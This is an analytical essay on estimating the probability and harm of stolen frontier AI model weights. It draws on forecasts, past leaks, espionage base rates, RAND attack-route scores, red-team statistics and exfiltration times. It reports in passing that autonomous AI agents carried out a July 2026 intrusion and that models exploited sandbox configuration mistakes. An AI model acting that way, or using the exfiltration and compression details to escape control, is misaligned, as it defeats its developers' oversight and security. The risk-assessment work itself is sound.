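The same figure is a poor estimate of R_stolen when the thief keeps the copy. The calculation covers novices, who could still use the model only through the developer's service, with its safeguards, so the risk from them would stay at 0.1%. The risk from the thief requires a separate calculation with different inputs, since a state or gang may have far more time, money and skill than a novice. That calculation doesn't require red-team results, because E(r) is zero once the safeguards are gone.

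Clymer and colleagues assume that the safeguards stay in place and give no probability that this assumption is wrong, so their result is a conditional estimate with p set to zero.

They also discuss protections outside the model, which would still work after a theft. Better defences for critical infrastructure, for example, would make an attack less likely to succeed or limit the damage if it did, whichever copy of the model the attacker used.

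### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives some evidence about the size of the gap for one harm. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% assuming AI had enabled half of non-experts to make living influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted a set of mitigations.

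The 1.25% and 0.4% estimates can't be used directly as R_open and R_closed, because the 0.4% reflects several mitigations together. These were a requirement that frontier models be proprietary, safeguards against jailbreaks, and a legal duty in major economies for companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders. If screening accounted for most of the reduction in risk, private weights contributed little to it, and a theft would reverse little of it.

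Screening would also continue after a theft, so if the weights leaked in a world with all the mitigations, the risk would presumably fall between 0.4% and 1.25%. With the invented 10% theft probability and full-year risks, the total would be between 0.4% and 0.485%, so theft would add at most 0.085 percentage points. This range is uncertain because the forecasters considered rules for the whole industry, not the security of one model, and because countries that pass screening laws might also be better prepared for epidemics in other ways.

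These studies also give a rough ceiling on the ratio of R_open to R_closed. Deploying a safeguarded model is unlikely to reduce the risk, so R_closed should be at least the baseline risk without the model. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians rise from 0.3% to 1.25%, a factor of about 4, and Righetti's central estimates rise by a factor of about 7. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%, a factor of 6. The invented factor of 10 is therefore on the high side for this harm. The ceiling applies only to total risk, because subtracting the baseline from both figures can make the ratio much larger.

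The forecasts have changed since the survey. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results of a mid-2025 randomised trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. They thought the likelihood of an outbreak would double if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement. However, the original participants underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Most expected that no model would match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The median expert had said that this achievement would put the annual risk at 1.5%.

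### How long a theft matters

A stolen model gives an attacker little extra if an equally capable one is free to download. The risk that theft adds therefore depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on the index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier measured a lag of three months, so the lag does not shrink steadily.

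The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although private testers may sometimes have used hosting services that made the open models perform worse. The lag also varies by skill. Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on a test built from 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, The Decoder reports. Writing exploits for a major browser is the kind of skill that might make a model worth stealing, so a general index could understate the lag that matters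 to a thief.

That period starts when the developer finishes the weights, but Epoch AI and AISI both compare models after release. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a thief could have something unavailable elsewhere for three months longer. With a four-month lag, the period would be seven months.

The running example shows what this does to the risk. The theft rate λ is about 0.105 per year, and the calculation assumes that theft raises the annual risk from 0.1% to 1% until a comparable open model appears, then makes no difference. If W is the length of the window in years, the expected time in which a stolen copy matters is:

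W − (1 − exp(−λW)) / λ

| Window | Expected share of the first year in which a stolen copy matters | Risk added by theft in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.6% | 0.005 percentage points |
| 7 months | 1.8% | 0.016 percentage points |
| 10 months | 3.6% | 0.032 percentage points |
| 12 months or more | 5.1% | 0.046 percentage points |

Shortening the window from twelve months to four cuts the added risk to about a ninth, because a theft has less time to happen and the thief has less time to use the copy before it loses its advantage. In the example, the three months of internal use roughly triple the added risk compared with releasing the model as soon as it is finished.

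Total risk does not necessarily fall when the window closes, because people who would have used a stolen copy can now use the open model. Harm becomes about as likely without a theft as with one, so R_closed rises towards R_open in the formula for total risk. A developer could therefore truthfully report that theft adds almost no risk even when the total risk is very high.

Some advantages also outlast the window. A state could use four months of exclusive access to find hundreds of software flaws and keep them for later, or to improve its own AI models. A group that began work on a virus during the window might finish after it closes. In both cases, the theft would have caused the harm, even though the harm happened after similar weights became freely available.

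An open model can match a closed one on a general index and still lack its dangerous skills. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering the training data greatly reduced a model's knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, although one attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. If the publishers of leading open models filtered successfully, or stopped publishing their best models, a stolen closed model could add to the risk of biological harm for years. But if open models already provide everything an attacker needs, stealing a better one may add little risk, even on the day its developer finishes it.

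A shorter lag should lower the probability of theft as well as the risk from each stolen copy, because a criminal who can download a similar model in four months has less reason to attempt an expensive theft today. Thieves who want a brief lead over a rival, or a skill that open models still lack, would be less deterred, so they would make up a larger share of those who still tried.

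## What do past leaks and espionage cases say about the rate of theft?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading model's weights from its developer's own systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no such case as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light by mid-November 2026. There have been two leaks, several break-ins that didn't obtain the weights, and one breach at a hosting company that exposed unfinished models.

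### Leaks and break-ins

RAND counts one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The sources it cites are about Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a Mistral AI model in January 2024. Meta had offered LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week after Meta announced the model, somebody put a copy on BitTorrent. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

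Both leaks meet the definition of theft, since someone passed the weights to people who had no right to them. They should still be counted separately, because Meta and Mistral had already given the weights to outsiders. Whoever leaked them had a usable copy outside the developer's control and only had to upload it, whereas stealing weights from a closed deployment requires getting past the developer's security. The leaks are therefore good evidence about what happens when a developer shares weights under restrictions, but weak evidence about theft from a developer that keeps them on its own servers.

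Other intruders got into leading developers' systems without reaching the weights. In early 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from staff discussions, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) describes how an xAI employee exposed a private key on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The key let anyone send requests to at least 60 private models, including unreleased versions of Grok. In April 2026, people outside Anthropic's group of approved partners gained access to Claude Mythos Preview.

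In the xAI and Anthropic incidents, outsiders could use a model without holding its weights, and the developer could stop them by cancelling their access. Any harm they did with that access belongs in R_closed. Counting these incidents as thefts would overstate p.

The closest thing to a weight theft since December 2025 happened at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. At first it reported no evidence of access to models, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). On 9 November it confirmed that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The exposed data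 included unfinished model weights, according to 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026).

This breach does not count as a theft of frontier weights because Fireworks hosts other companies' models and is not a frontier developer, the models were unfinished, and it is unclear whether the intruders made usable copies. But it shows how hosting companies can expose weights. In a second breach later in October, the attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). A developer that runs its models on another company's computers has to include that company's security in p.

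Security researchers had already shown that such an attack was possible. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how a team from the security company Wiz uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. They then broke out of the compartments that separate customers and reached other customers' private models and data. The researchers told the three companies, which fixed the weaknesses, but a thief would have kept the attack secret.

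The criminals behind the October breach seem to have wanted access to AI models rather than the weights. Greig reports that Fireworks linked the attack to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal such access and resell it while the victim pays the bills. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, counted nine platforms that disclosed incidents that month, and Infobae gives a later total of at least 14. With one stolen key, attackers made about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. A criminal who can sell access this easily has less reason to steal terabytes of weights and pay for the computers to run them. The same break-ins could still give a thief who wants the weights a way in.

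### What zero known thefts imply

A clean record rules out very high theft rates, and how high depends on the number of lab-years behind it. Suppose that five developers have each held frontier weights for three years, which makes 15 lab-years. This is an illustrative figure, not a count. If thefts happen independently at a constant rate of λ per lab-year, the expected number is 15λ and the chance of none is exp(−15λ). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

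exp(−15λ) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / 15 ≈ 3.0 / 15 = 0.2 thefts a year

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is 3 divided by the amount of exposure. A rate of 0.2 a year corresponds to an 18% annual probability of theft, calculated as 1 − exp(−0.2).

This assumes that every theft becomes public. If each theft has only a probability d of becoming public, independently of the others, then publicly known thefts happen at a rate of λd. With d at 0.3:

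exp(−15 × 0.3 × λ) = 0.05

λ ≈ 3.0 / 4.5 ≈ 0.67 thefts a year

At that rate, there would be about ten thefts in 15 lab-years. On average, about three would become public, but there would be a 5% chance that none did. The next table gives the bound for other values of d.

| Detection probability (d) | Upper bound on the theft rate per year | Equivalent annual theft probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 18% |
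| 0.5 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 86% |

These are upper bounds rather than best estimates, since the true rate could be close to zero. They also don't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate lies below the bound. To assign a probability to the rate itself, we need a prior estimate, which we can then update using the zero count.

The 10% annual theft probability in the running example is consistent with the record of zero known thefts. At that rate, we would expect 1.6 thefts in 15 lab-years. The chance of having no publicly known thefts would be 21% if every theft became public, and 62% if only 30% did (d = 0.3). The record is therefore weak evidence against a p of 10%, and hardly any evidence if most thefts stay secret.

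The result also depends on which events count. Counting the LLaMA and Mistral leaks as two events, without adding any lab-years, would raise the upper bound from 0.2 to 0.42 a year and give a simple estimate of 2/15, or 0.13 a year. Adding lab-years for every developer that shared weights under restrictions would lower both figures. The assessor should therefore choose the definition before counting, because otherwise the figure may reflect the answer they prefer.

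Lab-years from different periods are not equally informative, because both the weights and the attackers are changing. Weights that help find thousands of software flaws attract more thieves than the weights of a 2023 chatbot. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out from start to finish. OpenAI later found that the agents were probably its own. If only the latest year resembles the year ahead, the zero count provides almost no evidence about the rate of theft. The five developers then provide 5 lab-years instead of 15, and the upper bound rises to 0.6 with perfect detection and 2.0 with d at 0.3.

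### How many thefts stay secret?

RAND gives two reasons to expect a low d for capable attackers. As mentioned above, most of the state attacks its experts knew of were secret. Its list of attacks also includes a few advanced methods that several experts said states had used, although there was no public evidence of this. Neither reason gives a number for d, so the 0.3 is only illustrative.

For a theft to become public, someone has to discover and disclose it. If each step had a 55% chance, d would be about 0.3. Recent incidents show how either step can fail even after a company has discovered a problem or been warned of one. The security company GitGuardian warned the xAI employee about the exposed key on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April. Fireworks took about a month to establish that the October breach had affected models.

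Disclosure can take much longer. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 break-in in April 2023, but the public learnt of it only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024. A developer whose weights were stolen would have much stronger reasons to stay quiet, such as protecting its share price, keeping its customers and avoiding lawsuits. A government that learnt of the theft by spying on the thief might also keep it secret to protect its source.

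Weights may also have a higher d than most stolen secrets. RAND notes that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. A transfer of several terabytes is more conspicuous than a transfer of a few documents, at least if the developer watches its outgoing traffic and the thief is in a hurry. Estimates of d based on state attacks on email and documents may therefore be too low. However, a patient thief can send the file in small pieces, and an insider may be able to carry it out on a disk.

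Detection also depends on what the thief does next. If the weights appear online, the public will probably know within days, so d is close to 1. A state that keeps the copy secret could avoid discovery for years. Suppose d is 1 for publication, 0.5 for a criminal group and 0.1 for a state. With 15 lab-years and no known thefts, the upper bound is 0.2 a year for thefts that end in publication but 2.0 a year for thefts by states. If 80% of thefts are by states, 15% are by criminals and 5% end in publication, as in the earlier example, the average d is about 0.2 and the upper bound for all thefts is almost one a year.

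The clean record is therefore most informative about the outcome that matters most for mass-casualty attacks by individuals, and least informative about state espionage and sabotage. An assessor who uses the same d for every kind of theft would miss this difference.

Thefts that eventually become public may do so too late to be counted. Suppose every theft comes to light after two years on average, with a constant chance of discovery. If thefts were spread evenly over three years, the public would know of only 48% of them by the end. The upper bound would then be 0.41 thefts a year, twice the figure for immediate discovery.

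Developers could improve the evidence by reporting what they know. On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on competition with China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights, and asked what the companies did to prevent such access. Alper, who reported the request for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (in French), wrote that the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

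Full answers from developers would be more useful than another count of public thefts because they would include failed attempts. If developers reported 100 serious attempts and no successes, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success per attempt would be about 3%. That bound would be too low if successful attempts had gone unnoticed. The developers would also have to agree on what counts as serious, since a large company faces automated probes all day.

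### Older cases of espionage

With so little evidence from AI developers, an assessor may look to older thefts of valuable secrets. Common choices are atomic espionage, trade secret theft, and state intrusions into technology companies.

At least four people passed information to the Soviet Union from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs for the American Manhattan Project. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied an American design. The public knew of none of the four at that time, so a count of publicly known thefts from Los Alamos would have been zero. Britain charged Klaus Fuchs in February 1950, and the FBI arrested David Greenglass that June. Theodore Hall's role became public only in the 1990s, and Oscar Seborer's in 2019.

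Four spies at Los Alamos in its first three years or so would mean a rate above one a year and an annual theft probability above 63%. Los Alamos resembles a frontier AI developer in that a capable state badly wanted its secrets and many employees had access to them. But the spies mostly took knowledge, which they could carry in their heads or on a few sheets of paper, so they are a better precedent for theft of AI techniques than of weights. The Soviet Union was also a wartime ally that some of the scientists sincerely admired, and no government can count on having such admirers at an AI company today.

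Los Alamos is also famous because its security failed. Yet Germany, the original target of the secrecy, apparently learnt little about the bomb. Britain hid its ability to read German ciphers from Germany throughout the war, although thousands of people worked on it. But one of those people, John Cairncross, passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union. A fair base rate would count every comparable secret against every state that wanted it, including the cases where the state failed to get it, which a list of famous spies leaves out.

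Trade-secret cases involve companies more like today's AI developers. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into supercomputers. Google did not discover the uploads until December 2023. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

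Ding's case resembles weight theft in that an insider with legitimate access stole from a leading AI developer. He removed valuable material for months without anyone stopping him. However, the material was far smaller than a frontier model, and many engineers needed to read it, whereas few people need to copy a whole set of weights. A company could therefore fail to notice a thousand uploaded documents and still block a multi-terabyte transfer.

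Court records include only thefts that were discovered and prosecuted, so a rate based on them will be too low. They also omit companies that had no thefts, and leaving those companies out makes the rate too high. For example, ten known thefts in ten years is a rate of 0.05 per company per year if 20 companies held comparable secrets, but 0.002 if 500 did.

State intrusions provide the best evidence about the most capable attackers. In January 2010, Google announced that some of its intellectual property had been stolen in an attack from China, and that at least 20 other large companies had faced similar attacks. Few of those companies publicly disclosed the attacks. In 2020, Russian intelligence hid a back door in updates to SolarWinds's network-management software. The attackers went unnoticed for about nine months, until one of the victims, the security company FireEye, discovered them.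 Microsoft later said that the intruders had downloaded some of its source code.

These victims were large technology companies with professional security teams, and the attackers were states that might well want a frontier model. Source code, like weights, is a digital file that a thief can copy, but it is much smaller, and its owners usually let many more employees read it. The intrusions suggest that a determined state can often get inside such a company. They are much weaker evidence that it could then copy several terabytes from the company's most closely guarded machines.

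The SolarWinds case at least has a known number of potential targets. About 18,000 customers installed the compromised update, and the US government later estimated that the attackers had gone further into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The attackers apparently chose which customers to pursue, so these figures can't be used to calculate a success rate. A frontier AI developer would be among the first they chose, so dividing 100 by 18,000 would greatly understate its risk.

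None of these three classes of cases provides a theft rate that an assessor could use unchanged. Atomic espionage and trade-secret cases start from known thefts and leave out most of the targets that avoided theft. State intrusions involve relevant attackers, but the losses usually differ from weight theft. All three classes include thefts that stayed hidden for months, years or decades, so they are most useful for correcting the recorded count of zero weight thefts.

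### From compromised staff to stolen weights

One estimate of the insider threat at AI companies also draws on atomic espionage. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about the near future of AI, assumes that a rival state has compromised about 0.5% of the relevant staff at the leading American company. Dean calls this roughly consistent with the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's 1,000 most important employees, which would mean about five people.

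If each of n people with access has an independent 0.5% chance of being compromised, the formula for repeated attempts also gives the chance that at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^n

The probability of at least one compromised employee is then 9.5% among 20 people, 39% among 100 and 99% among 1,000. Dean assumes that around 1,000 employees of leading American AI companies could work with model weights as part of their daily research in late 2024. On these assumptions, if all of them had access, at least one would almost certainly be compromised.

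The 0.5% rate is uncertain. If it comes from five spies among 1,000 people, a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.16% to 1.2%. For 100 people with access, that range gives a 15% to 69% chance of at least one compromised employee. The range does not account for unidentified spies or for differences between wartime physicists and today's AI engineers.

The result is also not a probability of weight theft, because Dean defines compromised employees as people who are actively leaking sensitive information, and that information could be a description of a new training method. An employee who can pass on a useful idea in conversation may have no way to remove the weights. Dean's figures for the two kinds of theft are one kilobyte of secrets and two terabytes of weights a month, which differ by a factor of two billion, although Dean puts the difference at around a million.

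The percentage also describes the share of employees who are compromised at a given time, not how often thefts happen. A spy who stays for three years is counted in each of those years, but may not steal something every year. To turn the estimate into an annual p, an assessor also needs the probability that a compromised employee tries to take the weights that year and the probability that the attempt succeeds.

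As an illustration, if half of compromised employees try in a given year and one attempt in five succeeds, each person with access has a 0.5% × 50% × 20%, or 0.05%, chance of stealing the weights that year. The next table compares the results if attempts succeed or fail independently with the results if the same controls stop either every attempt or none.

| People with access | At least one compromised | Theft in a year, independent attempts | Theft in a year, shared controls |
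|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 39% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% | 18% |

If 1,000 people have access, the theft probability is well below 99% on either assumption. Cutting access to 20 people reduces it to about 1%, even if the company gets no better at spotting spies. The reduction could be smaller in practice, because a foreign service would concentrate on those 20 people and the 0.5% would no longer apply to them.

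The table covers only thefts by insiders working for a rival state. It leaves out outside hackers, who could get in without help from staff, and employees who might steal the weights for money or out of conviction. The one-in-five chance of success is the weakest input, because the historical spies mostly took papers and ideas, and no public case shows how an insider would fare against controls designed to stop terabytes of data from leaving.

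## What can red-team results and attack analysis say about theft?

Because there are no confirmed thefts to count, an assessor can divide a possible theft into steps and estimate how likely an attacker is to complete each one. Some of these estimates come from experts who know how attackers work, and others come from red-team exercises that test the developer's security rather than the model's safeguards.

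### RAND's scores for 38 routes

RAND listed 38 routes that could help an attacker reach a model's weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and scored each one for five classes of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. The next table counts the routes at each score.

| Attacker class | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 |
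|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 (amateurs) | 28 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| OC2 (professional opportunists) | 23 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| OC3 (crime syndicates and insiders) | 9 | 10 | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| OC4 (states, standard operations) | 1 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| OC5 (states, top priority) | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 20 |

The three routes that score 3 for amateurs are exploiting flaws in software the target hasn't updated, using exposed login details, and tricking staff. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3. Getting a spy hired scores 1 for OC1 through OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. It is one of nine routes that score 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for states, although RAND counts only eight in its text.

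RAND consulted 32 experts: 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies, six national security officials, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. They suggested scores, commented on drafts and debated the results at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the attack routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of single numbers, so RAND calls the scores a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about attacks involving spies, suppliers, physical break-ins or states, which a well-defended developer has most reason to fear, so the scores for those attacks are the least reliable.

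### Why a score is not a theft probability

RAND asked the experts to estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only widely available protections, roughly SL1. An operation counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The score also accounts for whether the attacker would be willing to use the route, and it applies to the most capable attacker in the class.

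Nine routes score 5 for OC4, but most of them only give the attacker a foothold. For example, an employee who falls for a fake login page may hand over an account that has no access to the weights. It would therefore be a mistake to treat each route as an independent 80% chance of stealing the weights, which would give an operation that tried all nine a 99.99995% chance of success.

Leading developers are also better protected than RAND's average company. Dean judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were at about SL2 for weights in December 2024, and that Google might be at SL3. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies in general at roughly SL3. RAND gives no way to convert its scores for better-protected companies. A route that scores 4 against an SL1 company might score 1 against an SL3 developer, or still score 4 if the developer had neglected it. For routes that attack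 a specific defence, however, RAND assumed that the target had that defence. Its scores for breaking into tamper-resistant hardware, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5, should therefore apply fairly well to a developer that uses such hardware.

The scores can also be too low as a guide to annual risk. Each covers a single operation, and a developer may face several a year. RAND expects capable attackers to have routes that are not on its list, and it marked social engineering, password cracking and the five AI-specific routes as likely to change very quickly. One of those five is distillation, which p excludes.

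RAND used the scores mainly to decide which defences belong at which security level. If a route scores above 1 for an attacker class, the matching level should include a defence against it. An assessor can similarly use the scores to list the routes that a theft estimate or red-team exercise should cover.

### Combining steps and routes

Suppose a thief has to get into the developer's network, reach a machine that holds the weights, and send them out before anyone intervenes. With invented chances of 50%, 20% and 20%, one attempt succeeds with a probability of:

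0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2%

At five independent attempts a year, this gives the 9.6% annual theft probability calculated earlier, close to the 10% in the running example.

Each figure after the first must be the chance for an attacker who has completed the earlier steps. Such attackers tend to be better than average, so multiplying the averages for all attackers underestimates the chance of completing every step. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have an 80% chance of completing each of three steps, while the rest have a 20% chance. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives a 12.5% chance of completing all three. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³, or 26%.

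The formula for repeated attempts also covers independent routes with different chances of success, s_1 to s_n. The chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − s_1) × (1 − s_2) × … × (1 − s_n)

When the chances are small, the formula gives almost the same result as adding them up. Three routes with a 2% chance each give 5.9%, close to the sum of 6%. Adding fails when the chances are large. Three routes with a 40% chance each would add up to 120%, but the formula gives 78%.

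Real routes usually share some steps. Suppose there are three ways into the network, each with a 50% chance of working, but all of them lead to the same machines and the same limit on outgoing data. The thief has an 87.5% chance of getting in and then a 4% chance of completing the two shared steps, so the total is 3.5%, compared with 5.9% if the routes shared no steps. Closing one of the three ways in would lower the total to 3%, while halving the chance of getting the weights out would lower it to 1.75%.

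Layers of defence can share weaknesses too. If four layers each stop 70% of attacks and fail independently, an attack gets through all four with a probability of 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If there is also a 5% chance that the attacker steals an administrator's account that can switch off all four, the probability rises to 5.8%, and almost all of it comes from the account. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that the company is designing systems in which a catastrophe would require several independent controls to fail at once. An assessor would need to check whether any one person, password or supplier could disable several of those controls.

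### Repeated attempts

Dean defines each level of weight security as a 95% chance of stopping an attempt, by the matching class of attacker, to steal the weights in under two months. The 95% is Dean's addition to RAND's levels. It sounds reassuring, but an attacker has time for six such attempts in a year. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

Three attackers who each made six attempts a year would raise the annual probability of theft to 60%. To keep it at 10%, the developer would have to stop 98.3% of attempts if there were six a year, and 99.4% if there were eighteen.

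The 95% could also describe an assessor's confidence that the defence works at all, in which case the annual probability of theft stays at 5% however often attackers try. The true probability is probably between 5% and 26%. Anyone who states a success rate for a defence should therefore say how much of the remaining risk comes from chance on each attempt and how much from doubt about whether the defence works.

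The number of serious attempts a year is hard to estimate from outside. RAND cites a Washington Post report that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, but that figure covers targets of every kind. RAND also points out that a state keeps its tools and infrastructure after an operation, so another attack costs much less than building the capability did. A failed attempt may therefore do little to discourage the next one.

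### What a red-team exercise can show

Suppose that a developer commissions eight independent exercises and the testers never obtain the weights. The 95% upper bound on their chance of success, s, follows in the same way as the bound on the theft rate:

(1 − s)⁸ = 0.05

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 31%

At five attempts a year, a 31% chance of theft per attempt would mean an annual theft probability of 85%. Lowering the per-attempt bound to 5% would take 59 exercises without a success, and lowering it to 2% would take 149. Few developers could arrange that many serious exercises before the model was obsolete.

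Eight failures are still useful evidence. The probability of seeing them is 85% if the true chance of success is 2%, but only 17% if it is 20%, so they favour the lower figure by about five to one.

A developer can learn more from the same number of exercises by testing the steps of a theft separately. One team could start outside the network, another with an ordinary employee's account, and a third on a machine that holds the weights. If each team failed in eight exercises, the upper bound on the probability of success at each step would be 31% with 95% confidence. The bound for the whole chain would be 0.31³, or about 3%, but with a lower confidence of at least 86%, because all three bounds have to hold at once. At that same confidence, 24 failed attempts at the whole theft would give a weaker bound of 7.8%. The method depends on each team starting with everything a real attacker would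 have gained by that point, such as passwords and knowledge of the network.

Successful exercises are harder to turn into a rate. The developer normally repairs the weakness that the testers used, so the next exercise tests a different system. Two successes in eight exercises don't imply a 25% chance of success today if the developer has since repaired both weaknesses. They still suggest that the system had serious flaws the developer's staff had missed, and that there may be more.

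These bounds apply only to attackers like the testers. A few specialists working for several weeks have fewer resources than the upper end of OC3. Red-team exercises also tend to leave out some of the methods that RAND scored highest for states.

| Usually left out | Why | RAND's scores for OC3, OC4 and OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited insiders | Testers can't bribe or blackmail real employees | Bribery and extortion: 4, 4, 5 |
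| Suppliers | A developer can't authorise an attack on another company | Services and equipment: 4, 5, 5 |
| Unknown vulnerabilities | Testers seldom have a stock of unpublished flaws | Ready access to many such flaws: 2, 4, 5 |
| Long campaigns | Most contracts last weeks or months | Not scored separately |

A developer can imitate some of an attacker's methods in a red-team exercise. For SL3, RAND recommends using an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code, and including insider threats in the exercise. Giving a tester an employee's account shows what a recruited employee could do, but the probability that a foreign intelligence service recruits one has to be estimated from other evidence, such as the history of espionage.

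AI developers have published little that an assessor could put into these formulas. *Security on the path to AGI* announced that the security firm SpecterOps was running continuous simulated attacks on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes an internal campaign where more than 250 people searched for weaknesses across over 100 service areas and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. These figures show that OpenAI had many issues to fix, but not whether any of them would have helped a thief reach the weights.

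Anthropic has been similarly selective. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of recent internal tests of unreleased models found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The review did find several configuration mistakes that models had used. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI use and found several new vulnerabilities. These results don't include a success rate for stealing weights, and neither company appears to have published one.

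### How long it takes to copy the weights

A thief who reaches the weights over a network still has to send them out, which takes the file size divided by the thief's upload rate. If the transfer takes T days and the developer has a fixed chance q of noticing it each day, the chance that it finishes unnoticed is (1 − q)^T.

According to the blog post on Anthropic's risk report, the company lists ten controls that protect its weights, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The published report redacts caveats about six of the ten, so outsiders can't tell how tight the data limits are.

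The large size of model weights may protect them less than it seems to. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves could shrink the file 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, which would cut the transfer from months to days. They tested the compression on small models and used a simple formula to estimate the transfer time for a large one. No one has measured either in a real theft.

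The next table applies their range to a 3.6-terabyte model, the size they assume for one similar to GPT-4, under the hypothetical cap of one megabit per second used earlier. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection per day. The last column is for a developer with better monitoring.

| Reduction in file size | Transfer time | Finishes unnoticed, 0.1% detection per day | Finishes unnoticed, 1% detection per day |
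|---|---|---|---|
| None | 333 days | 72% | 3.5% |
| 16 times | 21 days | 98% | 81% |
| 100 times | 3.3 days | 99.7% | 97% |

Most transfers succeed when monitoring is weak, so a smaller file makes little difference, but with better monitoring, a sixteenfold reduction in file size raises the chance of success from 3.5% to 81%. Brown and colleagues' result therefore matters most to developers that rely on a slow connection to give their monitoring time to work. Such a developer could restore the original transfer time by lowering its cap on the outgoing data rate to a sixteenth of its current level, but if the model serves the public, the cap must still leave room for its answers.

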